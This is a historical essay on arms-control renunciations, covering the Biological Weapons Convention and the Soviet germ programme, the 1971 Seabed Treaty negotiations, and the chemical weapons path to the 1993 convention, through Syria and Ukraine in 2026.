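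The United States accepted an unverifiable ban in the Biological Weapons Convention, although some of its officials had opposed this in 1969, warning that endorsing such a ban would weaken American demands for inspection elsewhere. It could do so because it no longer had the weapons and did not expect to want them back. The convention required almost nothing of the United States beyond what Nixon had already ordered.

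### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention required the Soviet Union to give up a large programme. Moscow had worked on germ weapons since 1928 and greatly enlarged the effort in the early 1970s, at about the time it signed the convention. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that outwardly made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

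In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States protested, but its evidence was incomplete and the Soviet explanation was possible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

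The lack of inspections does not fully explain the Soviet decision. A chance to cheat undetected matters only to a government that wants the banned weapon. The Soviet Union also had an enormous nuclear arsenal, so every argument Kissinger's staff made that biological weapons were redundant applied equally to Moscow. Soviet leaders either disagreed with the Americans about the weapon's value or weighed other considerations alongside it.

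Suspicion was probably one reason for the Soviet expansion. Wampler lists several reasons why Soviet officials believed that the United States had never stopped its own program. A retired American general had written in 1964 about stopping a Soviet invasion with germs, and Nixon's order left room for research on offensive methods. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in violation of the ban. The Soviet expansion had already begun by then, so this revelation cannot explain its start, but it may have helped to prolong it.

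Soviet scientists and institutions also had an interest in a weapons programme. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that the new molecular biology had military uses, which brought money to a field that Stalin's government had crippled. And because the programme was secret and Soviet society was closed, it attracted none of the public criticism that had prompted Laird to ask for a review and had helped make germ weapons unattractive in Washington.

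In Downs and colleagues' model, the United States had almost nothing to gain from cheating, so it kept its promise without any threat of punishment. The Soviet Union saw a large gain and faced negligible punishment because nobody could prove a violation. The same ban therefore demanded far more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. In 1969 Kissinger's staff had written that no nation was known to consider biological weapons important to its security. This was an accurate account of what was known, but the director of the CIA planned to tell Nixon that the United States knew very little about Soviet capabilities and intentions. Nixon nevertheless assured the public that American intelligence would watch other countries' programmes carefully.

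Regis concluded from the Soviet violation that Nixon's decision was naive and one of the grandest failures in recent political history. Tucker considers this much too harsh and argues that many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Both arguments depend on a counterfactual that nobody can test. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s as a party to the convention, and Iraq built biological weapons after signing but before ratifying, so the norm did not stop everyone. But the Soviet programme was already four decades old in 1969, and Moscow seems unlikely to have ended it if the United States had kept its own. The American renunciation may have neither improved Soviet behaviour nor made it worse.

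### The convention in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention now has nearly 190 parties, and no state has withdrawn, but it still has no verification system. In the 1990s its parties negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and site visits. The administration of President George W. Bush rejected it in July 2001 because it doubted that the measures could detect cheating and feared that they would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. By then the United States was protecting the secrecy of its laboratories more than any weapon, much as it had protected its spy satellites in 1963.

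The parties have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks since the late 1980s, but many parties never file them. A secretariat of a few people in Geneva supports the convention. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to propose improvements, including on compliance, but by the end of 2025 it had not produced an agreed verification system. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, with a verification system based on artificial intelligence. The next full review of the convention is due by 2027.

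The United States continues to accuse Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive programmes, which both deny. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military work, and filed a complaint with the Security Council. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, and the proposal failed. The episode showed that the complaint procedure can settle little when a great power is the accuser or the accused.

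### What each side gave up

By the first of the six tests for whether a renunciation involved a sacrifice, the United States appears to have given up more here than in Antarctica or orbit, because it closed a working programme and destroyed its stocks over the next three years. But the programme was cheap, and four-fifths of the spending went on research, development and testing. Private papers, the second test, show unusually clearly that the Joint Chiefs were the only group in the government that wanted to keep the weapons, and even they ranked them well below chemical ones.

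The United States had overwhelming legal substitutes for biological weapons, since Nixon gave up none of his nuclear weapons and kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation. The fourth test, what a state refuses to give up at the same time, shows which weapons the United States wanted to keep. It insisted on keeping tear gas, which Laird said was saving American lives in Vietnam and which Attorney General John Mitchell also wanted for the police, but nobody made a comparable argument for biological weapons.

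The option to return to biological weapons was worth more than the weapons themselves. Closing Pine Bluff increased the time the United States needed to resume production from 30 days to two or three years. Pedersen suggested that in wartime the country could convert commercial drug plants sooner. Vannoy conceded that this might be possible, but said that the means of delivery would be as hard to rebuild as the agents. The United States was unlikely to need biological weapons within that period while it had nuclear weapons. Losing the option might have been serious if a treaty had sharply reduced the nuclear arsenal, as Vannoy imagined, but no treaty did.

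As a hedge, Nixon's order still allowed research into whatever offensive methods the country had to understand to defend itself, which the chiefs had argued any defensive programme needed. McRae thought the absence of engineering for mass production distinguished defensive research. A government could apply that rule to its own laboratories, but foreign observers had no way to check it. Defensive laboratories also keep dangerous skills and materials in existence. In 2010 the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove it.

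The CIA's hidden stock broke Nixon's order, but it is weak evidence of what the armed forces wanted, because it was small and the agency had long kept such agents for assassinations, not for war. Soviet leaders spent heavily on their violation for nearly two decades despite the risk of exposure, and its scale is strong evidence that they wanted biological weapons.

A state's response when a weapon becomes more useful is a final test of whether it wanted the weapon. In 1973, after the convention was signed but before it entered into force, biologists in California learned to move genes from one organism to another, which promised weapons more controllable than those Nixon had dismissed. Soviet planners treated this as a reason to expand their weapons programme. The United States stayed in the convention, though any party may leave on three months' notice, and spent its money on vaccines, detection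 and other defences. Its restraint after biological weapons became more promising is stronger evidence that it did not want them than anything Wheeler or Laird said in 1969. Because of secrecy around defensive research, outsiders cannot be certain how complete that restraint has been.

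## The Seabed Treaty of 1971

Nuclear missiles on the ocean floor existed only on paper, whereas the Army had germ weapons in storage when Nixon renounced them. Governments began discussing the seabed in the 1960s because new equipment was bringing its oil and minerals within reach, while the law on who could use it was unclear. According to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, many also feared that states would build missile bases there. In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes, and the General Assembly set up a committee to study the idea.

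The treaty opened for signature in February 1971 and came into force in May 1972. Its parties promise not to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or beneath the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* (1972) remarks that nobody ever explained how emplanting differs from emplacing. The United Nations' definition of weapons of mass destruction includes lethal chemical and biological weapons.

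The treaty also bans launchers and any other facility specifically designed to store, test or use such weapons. American officials had learned from the earlier ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which is narrower. In a study that Smith (1969) sent to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, they noted that a ban on launchers would avoid the kind of trouble that followed the Soviet fractional orbital missile. An observer who found a launcher would have evidence of a violation without having to prove that it held a warhead.

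Most military uses of the seabed remain legal. A missile submarine may rest on the bottom or anchor to it. States may install listening equipment, conventional mines and manned bases. A coastal state may also put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its shore, and may let an ally put them beneath its territorial waters.

### Turtle, Sinbad and Rocksite

The American government began debating a ban in the spring of 1968, after Moscow called for keeping all military activity off the seabed. The State Department's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968) shows what the Pentagon was considering for the ocean floor. General Wheeler listed Turtle, a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom; Sinbad, a submersible whose middle section would stay in place while its end sections provided transport and support; and Rocksite, a set of tunnels for missiles in capsules.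 He also mentioned ULM, a mobile platform for long-range missiles, which almost certainly became the Trident submarine. None of them was in the Pentagon's five-year development programme.

The seabed appealed to planners because missiles there would be hard to find. Light, radar and most radio waves fade quickly in water, so an enemy has to search mainly by sound, and a missile in a capsule makes very little. But a fixed missile can be a target from the day an enemy finds it, because it can't move away as a submarine can. Water also makes it hard to send orders to a missile. Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, pointed out that a country threatening the United States from the seabed would need a communications system, which the Americans could probably detect, and would have to move a great deal of material to the site. He also worried about how to protect the weapons from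 theft or accidental triggering.

Cost was another objection. Edward Wenk, an adviser on marine policy, told the meeting that one small research submarine had cost $60 million and that a weapons system would cost enormously more. The Pentagon did not dispute this. In June, *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* (Nitze, 1968) enclosed a memorandum for Johnson from Defense Secretary Clark Clifford. The memorandum recorded general agreement that most fixed systems at sea would cost more than mobile ones or missiles on land, and that the proposed ban would prohibit nothing in the Pentagon's current or projected plans.

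The Joint Chiefs nevertheless warned of "a potential for grave harm", and they repeated the phrase in April 1969. They in effect conceded that seabed missiles had no present value, but they wanted to keep the option of deploying them later. Soviet missiles were improving, and Wheeler asked his colleagues to consider what the problems might be in twenty years, when the ocean floor might be a desirable place for American weapons. The chiefs also argued that a ban would take away an American advantage, because the United States had easier access to deep water, while the Soviet Union had more than twice as much land on which to spread its missiles.

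The geographical argument was weaker than it sounded. Easy access to deep water helps submarines at least as much as it helps missiles on the seabed, and the ban did not cover submarines. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, a paper by two members of Kissinger's staff, reports that the chiefs' own staff expected them to lose.

The chiefs had a better point about cheating. American intelligence estimated in August 1968 that the United States could probably detect missiles under the open ocean before a substantial number were operational. It might miss a small number for some time, and it had almost no chance of finding nuclear mines that needed no outside control. These gaps mattered less than they would have for a more useful weapon, because a few hidden missiles would have added little to arsenals of thousands of warheads, and the Americans expected to find any force large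 enough to matter.

### The superpowers' two drafts

The main forum for arms talks, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, reconvened in Geneva on 18 March 1969. In *Letter From President Nixon to the U.S. Representative*, Nixon told Gerard Smith, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that a seabed agreement would "prevent an arms race before it had a chance to start". Smith had just called the seabed the only item on the Geneva agenda that appeared negotiable, in a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

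The Soviet delegation's opening proposal was much broader. According to Dore (1982) in *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space*, the Soviet draft would have banned bases, fortifications and every other military object from the seabed beyond 12 miles, and opened all installations there to reciprocal inspection.

The Soviet draft would have required Moscow to give up very little. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation, and that the Soviets were thought to have little or nothing there to inspect. The most important American system was SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that tracked Soviet submarines. Soviet officials already knew about it, and their draft would have required the United States to remove it.

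The United States refused because, according to the Arms Control Association, it considered submarine systems and other technologies vital to its defence. The draft it presented on 22 May banned only fixed weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms, beyond 3 miles from the coast. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) assured allies that the ban would not affect surveillance or missile submarines, and that the word "fixed" kept open the option of mobile systems on the seabed.

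The 3-mile limit came from the Pentagon, even though a narrower exempt strip made the ban larger. The United States recognised only 3 miles of territorial sea, and it hoped to concede 12 in return for a right to pass through and over straits. Without that right, wider claims would in time enclose more than 100 straits. The chiefs preferred barring missiles from nine more miles of seabed around every coast, including their own, to weakening the US position in that bargain.

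On 19 August the Soviet Union dropped its demand for full demilitarization, on condition that the United States accept 12 miles. Smith urged Secretary of State William Rogers to agree, observing in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (Smith, 1969) that Moscow had given up a strong propaganda advantage and that most allies preferred 12 miles anyway. Washington accepted in September.

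The Soviets also wanted to remove the word "fixed". The State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) agreed to this if the negotiating record showed that submersibles resting on the bottom counted as ships. Diplomats were to add, only if asked, that this did not protect vehicles that could move only while touching the seabed. The United States thus gave up Turtle, or at least any version that could not swim. Keeny and Halperin had predicted this exchange in April and considered none of the disputed points to be of overriding importance. The two governments agreed on a joint draft in October.

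### Who wanted inspectors

In the seabed negotiations, the two superpowers swapped their usual positions on inspection. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, told Laird that opposing an inspection article would reverse the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should have one.

The chiefs argued that a right to inspect would not help with the hard part, which was finding a suspicious object. International law already let a state photograph or X-ray an object on the seabed, so an inspection article would add only the right to take it apart. Other countries could then press the United States to disclose where its underwater devices were and what they did. The argument about finding objects was sound, but secrecy probably mattered more to the chiefs, as it had when they opposed inspection of satellites in 1963.

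The final text lets each party observe what others do on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, provided it doesn't interfere. A party may use its own means or ask other countries for help, and it can take serious doubts to the UN Security Council. The United States accepted the word "verify" but insisted that it implied no right to enter an installation and no duty to disclose lawful activities.

Each side's refusals are easier to interpret here than in the SALT talks. Both countries kept their submarines, and the United States also kept its underwater microphones and fought for its passage through straits. Both gave up seabed missiles, which neither was building. However, the records are American, and Soviet planners may have had ideas for the seabed that the Americans did not know about.

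### Diversion or prevention

Some governments suspected that the superpowers had chosen an easy subject on purpose. In a United Nations debate in late 1969, one delegate asked whether the superpowers really believed that nuclear weapons on the seabed threatened the strategic balance, or were trying to draw attention away from nuclear disarmament. The study that Smith had sent to Kissinger shows that the suspicion was partly right. In it, American officials listed several advantages of a seabed agreement, including that it would give the Geneva committee something suitable to debate and could reduce pressure for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests.

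They also had reasons that had little to do with the ocean. Non-nuclear states were being asked to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Washington wanted to show that it too would accept limits. It also wanted to avoid a public defeat. In 1968, *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)* described the basic issue as how to avoid "a bloody nose" over the Soviet proposal.

A later criticism, made in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, is that missile submarines get around the goal of a nuclear-free seabed. This is true, but a treaty that also banned them would have been a far deeper agreement, and neither superpower was willing to consider one.

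Defenders of the treaty replied that prevention has to come early. William Foster, Smith's predecessor, told the Committee of Principals that "non-armament" was usually much easier than disarmament. Once one side had put missiles on the seabed, its armed services and contractors would have had a stake in keeping them, and the other side might have felt obliged to follow. But the same officials also wrote that neither superpower had much incentive to put missiles there, so the treaty probably did not stop a race between them.

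The argument is more plausible for weaker nuclear powers. A crude nuclear mine needs little technology, and Wenk thought that a country with a small arsenal, such as China, might find one useful. Nitze answered that countries don't ordinarily lay mines in peacetime, and that the treaty would not hold in a war. China joined the treaty in 1991, but France never has. Neither is known to have put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor.

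The treaty met little resistance once the chiefs had lost. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Seabed arms control treaty* (1972) records a one-day hearing, held on 27 January, in 44 pages. The Senate consented to ratification less than three weeks later.

### Wheeler's twenty years

The danger Wheeler feared arrived in about ten years. By the late 1970s, accurate Soviet warheads threatened American missile silos, and the Pentagon wanted a safer place to base its next large missile, the MX. Around 1980 it reviewed about thirty schemes. One of them, Orca, would have moored missiles in capsules to the ocean floor, which the treaty forbade outside coastal waters. Dore mentions another proposal, to put the MX on hundreds of conventionally powered submarines, which would have been legal. The Air Force eventually placed fifty MX missiles in existing silos, and the Navy built Trident submarines.

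So the chiefs were right that the United States might later need a new place to hide its missiles, but the seabed was not a good choice even then. No administration tried to amend the treaty or leave it, although a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake.

Both superpowers later agreed to give up the option of putting such weapons on the seabed near their own coasts. The American study of 1969 had counted on many thousands of square miles of coastal seabed where the United States could still develop and deploy them. SALT II banned launchers on the seabed everywhere, including in internal waters, and START repeated the ban. A government that gives up this fallback too probably doesn't expect to want the weapons. But the ban lapsed with START, and the coastal strip became available again.

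Russia may have taken an interest in basing missiles on the seabed. Since the 2010s Russian media have described a missile called Skif that would sit on the seabed until ordered to launch, and German broadcasters reported in 2025 that NATO was watching the project. The evidence is thin, and nobody has publicly shown that Russia has deployed one. A nuclear-armed Skif in the open ocean would break the treaty, and so would an empty launcher specifically designed for a nuclear warhead. A conventional version would be legal anywhere on the high seas.

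The reports link the tests to the White Sea, a large gulf in north-western Russia that the Soviet Union claimed as internal waters in 1969. The United States wanted to measure the 12-mile limit from the low-water line along every coast, so that the ban would reach into such seas. The final treaty instead uses the baselines of a 1958 convention, which allows for historic bays. Russia could therefore probably keep nuclear missiles on the floor of the White Sea without breaking the treaty. If it has done so, seabed missiles have become useful to one of the original parties, though not yet useful enough to make it break the treaty.

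The treaty does not cover Poseidon, the nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed torpedo that Putin announced in 2018, because a submarine carries it and it then travels through the water. If Russia left one on the floor of the open ocean to wait for orders, most governments would probably call that emplacing a nuclear weapon. Russia could reply that Poseidon is a vessel resting on the bottom, like the submersibles that American negotiators took care to protect in 1969.

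## Chemical weapons and the road to the 1993 convention

The superpowers had no missiles on the seabed when they banned them there, but they did have large stocks of poison gas when they agreed to destroy it. By 1990 the United States held more than 30,000 tons of chemical agents and the Soviet Union probably at least 40,000, according to estimates by the law professor David Koplow in WHYY's *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means*. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its parties to destroy all their chemical weapons. Either the two governments no longer valued gas by then, or they gave up a weapon they still wanted.

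### What gas did for armies

Chemical agents such as chlorine and phosgene damage the lungs, while mustard burns the skin, eyes and airways. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme that muscles need in order to relax, so the victim stops breathing. Sarin evaporates within hours, but mustard and VX can stay dangerous on the ground for days.

Gas can reach people whom bullets and most shells cannot, because it flows into trenches, cellars and caves. A lasting agent can also close a road, port or airfield without troops to hold it. Even the threat of gas hampers an enemy by forcing soldiers to work in masks and suits. But gas did not decide the First World War. Both sides soon had masks and gas of their own, so neither gained a lasting advantage. Gas injured about 1.3 million people and killed about 90,000 of them, roughly 1 percent of the war's military dead.

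### Why strong armies needed it less

In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald observe that, of the recent innovations in offensive warfare, gas is the easiest to defend against. A good mask protects the lungs, a charcoal-lined suit protects the skin, and an injection of atropine can save some victims of nerve agents. By the 1970s the main armies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact had all of these. Gas could still kill many of their soldiers in a surprise attack, but it did far less harm to troops who had a few minutes' warning.

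The effects of gas also depended on the weather. At Loos in 1915, the wind blew some of the British army's own chlorine back over its trenches. Shells and bombs later made it easier to place gas on a target, but nobody could predict precisely how long the ground would stay deadly, because that varied with heat, rain and wind. If attackers needed to cross ground they had contaminated, they had to wear protective suits and wash down their vehicles.

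The weapons were also a burden in peacetime. In 1969 a leak at an American depot on Okinawa made more than twenty people ill, and the United States removed its stock from the island two years later. The army had stopped making lethal agents by then, so its weapons were aging. The M55, a rocket filled with nerve agent, was among the worst. It leaked, and the army no longer used its launcher.

Meanwhile, more accurate bombs reduced the need for gas, which makes up for poor aim at an airfield or bunker by covering a wide area. American pilots used laser-guided bombs in large numbers over North Vietnam in 1972, and by 1991 they could hit individual aircraft shelters.

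### The case that gas still worked

The Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 is the best evidence that gas can be militarily useful. From 1983 Iraqi forces used mustard and later nerve agents to break up massed Iranian infantry attacks. Many Iranian soldiers had no masks, or had beards that kept their masks from sealing. In April 1988 Iraq retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days with a combination of gas, artillery and armour. Historians disagree about how much the gas contributed, because the Iraqi army had also grown and trained hard, and the United States was giving it intelligence. But Iraq kept using gas for five years, so its commanders probably thought it was useful.

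Iraq's success with gas is weak evidence of how well it would have worked against NATO, because Iran's troops were badly protected. The strongest argument for using gas against a modern army was that protective gear itself made troops less effective. In American field trials during the 1980s, units in full protective gear took longer to attack, needed more time for radio messages and more often fired on their own side. Soldiers in suits overheat, see and hear poorly, and cannot easily eat or sleep.

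The Pentagon used this to argue that gas was worth keeping even if it killed few people. If only Soviet forces could use it, NATO troops would have to fight in suits while the Soviets fought without them. The threat of chemical retaliation would force both sides to wear suits. On this argument, a nuclear threat could not fully replace the chemical one, because Soviet commanders might doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over a gas attack on an airfield.

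### From a pause in production to a ban

When Nixon kept chemical weapons in 1969, he promised only that the United States would not use lethal gas first. The United States ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1975 but kept the right to respond to a chemical attack with chemical weapons.

The army wanted to replace its ageing stock with *binary weapons*. A binary shell is much safer to store and move because it keeps two less poisonous chemicals apart until it is fired. Firing breaks the barrier between them, and they form nerve agent in flight. Congress refused for years to pay for production. In 1983 the Senate split evenly twice on the issue, and Vice President George H.W. Bush broke both ties in favour of the weapons.

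In a 1985 compromise, Congress allowed binary production under strict conditions and ordered the army to destroy its older weapons by 1994. The first binary shells were made in December 1987, eighteen years after the pause began. But no European ally would store the new shells on its soil in peacetime, and by 1990 two American chemical firms had refused to sell the army an ingredient it needed.

In June 1990 Bush, now president, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut each stockpile to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. Their agreement never came into force. Bush still wanted to keep about 2 percent of the American stock until every country capable of making such weapons had joined a worldwide ban. He dropped that plan in May 1991. He also promised that once a convention took effect the United States would not use chemical weapons "for any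 reason, including retaliation" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library). The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that this in effect matched an offer the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had made in September 1989.

Bush cited the Gulf War, which had ended less than three months earlier, as a reason for the change. Iraq had not used its gas in that war, and historians still dispute why. Bush's secret directive for the war shows what he thought would deter Iraq. It made replacing Iraq's leaders an American objective if they used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and did not mention responding with gas.

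Negotiators in Geneva finished the text in August 1992 (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The convention came into force in April 1997 and bans its parties from developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Its definition of these weapons covers any toxic chemical unless the type and quantity fit a permitted purpose, so the ban automatically applies to newly invented poisons.

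The treaty on germ weapons had no inspectors, but this one created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors watch the destruction of stocks and visit chemical plants. A party may also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another party's territory. The accused state can hide unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No party used this right in the convention's first 25 years. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. These measures fit the argument of Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements carry more enforcement, since governments had more reason to cheat on this convention than on the seabed treaty.

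American opponents argued that the United States would be giving up a valuable deterrent. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Heritage Foundation, urged the Senate to seek a new treaty that let the country keep a chemical deterrent against Russia, Iraq and North Korea. *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, also from Heritage, held that only protective gear and the threat of chemical retaliation could remove the danger to American troops. The Senate nevertheless approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

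### Uselessness or taboo

Price and Tannenwald argue that chemical weapons carry a *taboo*, a shared belief that decent states do not use them. They reject the view that gas had simply become obsolete, which would imply that states gave up almost nothing in the convention. They argue that a lack of usefulness cannot explain the taboo, because armed forces often rated gas favourably. Their best example is the Pacific war. They write that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind, yet the United States did not use it. They also cite the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

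Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Until May 1945, Allied leaders had to consider that using gas in the Pacific might lead Germany to use it against Britain. Washington accused the Soviet Union of chemical attacks in Afghanistan, although the evidence was poor. The governments that used gas on a large scale chose victims who could do little to retaliate: Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen, and Iraq, at first, against Iran. This pattern supports Scharre and Lamberth's view that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

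Fear of retaliation did not prevent firebombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships, though these were horrible too. Price and Tannenwald ask why gas frightened governments in a way that other weapons didn't, and they trace the difference to a series of historical accidents.

In 1899 the Hague Conference banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had one. Delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it mattered little. Armies ignored it in 1915. After the war, chemical companies seeking tariffs and gas-warfare departments trying to avoid being shut down exaggerated what gas might do to cities, which frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on the first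 use of gas anyway. Other delegates went along partly because they thought it only repeated earlier promises. The Washington ban never took legal effect, but it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

So the 1899 ban, which required no sacrifice from states, made a more demanding one possible a quarter of a century later. The example supports the managerial school's hope that shallow agreements can deepen, though the later ban also depended on a war, a scare and a determined minister.

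The taboo also affected how useful gas was to armies. Historians generally agree that gas was absent from the battlefields of the Second World War partly because armies were unprepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that law and public disgust had helped keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, so the lack of preparation was partly an effect of the ban. Many officers also disliked gas for practical reasons, which makes it hard to say how much the law contributed.

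The order of events is clearer in the United States after 1969. The country stopped producing lethal agents before guided bombs were common, while the Joint Chiefs still valued gas highly. The army already had a large stock, so the pause did little military harm at first. But the pause lasted because Congress kept refusing money, and over those years the weapons leaked and their launchers went out of service. By the time Congress ordered the old stock destroyed in 1985, much of it had become nearly useless through neglect that was partly political. Opposition from allies and suppliers then made the binary shells meant to replace it less useful too, since shells kept in Arkansas could not be used to counter a surprise attack in Germany.

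The changes between 1989 and 1991 had different causes. The Warsaw Pact fell apart, which removed the prospect of the war for which the army had designed the binary shells, and the Gulf War showed what precise bombing could do. Bush's 1991 concession therefore did follow a real loss of military value, but the 1969 pause came before most of that loss and caused some of it. The v in the cost formula was not a fixed property of the weapon, because stigma lowered it over two decades by keeping the army from getting money, storage sites and materials.

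Governments also changed how they talked about gas. Germany defended its first chlorine attacks by saying that gas was no crueller than blowing men to pieces, and an American senator called it more humane than bayonets during the debate on the Geneva Protocol. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war, and even then its officials said they supported the general rule against it. According to BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that the long habit of not using gas strengthened the taboo more than any law did.

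### The bill for destruction

The army took thirty-three years to burn or neutralise its stock. It began on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific in 1990 and destroyed the last rocket, filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, having missed the convention's 2007 deadline and a five-year extension. An early estimate put the cost at about $1.7 billion. In Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023), John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns against weapons of mass destruction, put the total at around $40 billion. Task & Purpose, citing the *New York Times*, gives $42 billion. Neither figure is official, but both imply a cost of more than $1.3 million per ton of agent.

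GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997), by Congress's auditors, explained that cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and local communities accepted the disposal method, so the gas itself was not the main reason for the overrun. PBS reports that people around the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky opposed a plan in the 1980s to incinerate 520 tons there, and the dispute lasted decades. By October 2003 the program had destroyed only 26 percent of the stock, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons*. The last tenth, in Kentucky and Colorado, needed new plants that used other methods. In 2017 the Pentagon expected destroying that tenth to cost $12.1 billion, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018), or nearly $4 million a ton.

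Very little of this should count toward the gross cost of the convention. Congress ordered the destruction of the old weapons more than seven years before anyone signed, and the United States would have had to deal with the same local residents and environmental laws without a treaty. Storing leaking rockets also cost money. The convention added the small stock of binary weapons to what had to be destroyed, set an international deadline, and removed the option of stopping halfway.

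Russia found the cost of destroying its stockpile a more serious obstacle to joining. It finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 with substantial foreign funding, including about $1 billion from the United States for a single plant. A state that renounces a weapon before building it avoids this cost.

### The states that stayed out

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the convention when the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, calls all four nonsignatories, but Israel signed in 1993 and has never ratified. The convention still had 193 members in November 2026.

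Egypt ties its position to Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons. According to Price and Tannenwald, this was the general Arab objection in the 1990s, when Arab governments asked why they should give up the "poor man's atomic bomb" while others kept the real one. Gas is a poor substitute for a nuclear weapon, but it may be the best that a state without one can get. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein gave a speech threatening Israel with chemical weapons, which the White House condemned (Fitzwater 1990, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Iraq's Threat To Use Chemical Weapons*).

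Israel's reasons for not ratifying the convention probably include its neighbours' arsenals, above all Syria's, and a reluctance to let inspectors near secret sites. North Korea denies having chemical weapons, but South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated its stock at 2,500 to 5,000 tons. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, and gas shells would make the threat worse at little expense. Now that North Korea has nuclear weapons, gas should matter less to it, though its policy has not changed. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has no known stock.

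### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) puts the dead at more than 1,400 civilians. Price (2013) pointed out in *The World's Red Line* that gas had moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. That year he also argued, in a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva, that the denials from both sides in Syria were reinforcing the taboo, an effect he called counter-intuitive.

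The optimism looks less justified now. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and gave them up for destruction, but kept part of its programme. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, OPCW investigators had by January 2026 named those responsible for seven chemical attacks in Syria. Most involved chlorine, which any country may own because water treatment and industry need it. Government forces dropped it on rebel-held towns, where it sank into cellars where people were sheltering from explosives. Bashar al-Assad's regime kept denying everything, and so still acknowledged in words the rule it was breaking.

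Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places that the old one had closed. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs. Nineteen questions about Syria's original declaration were still open. *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (Massoud, 2026) treats the work as a break with Assad. The discoveries also show how much a determined government had hidden for more than a decade from the most intrusive inspections in any worldwide arms treaty.

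### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention lets police forces use tear gas but forbids it "as a method of warfare". Ukraine says that Russian forces have broken this rule more than 14,000 times since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of the cases. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

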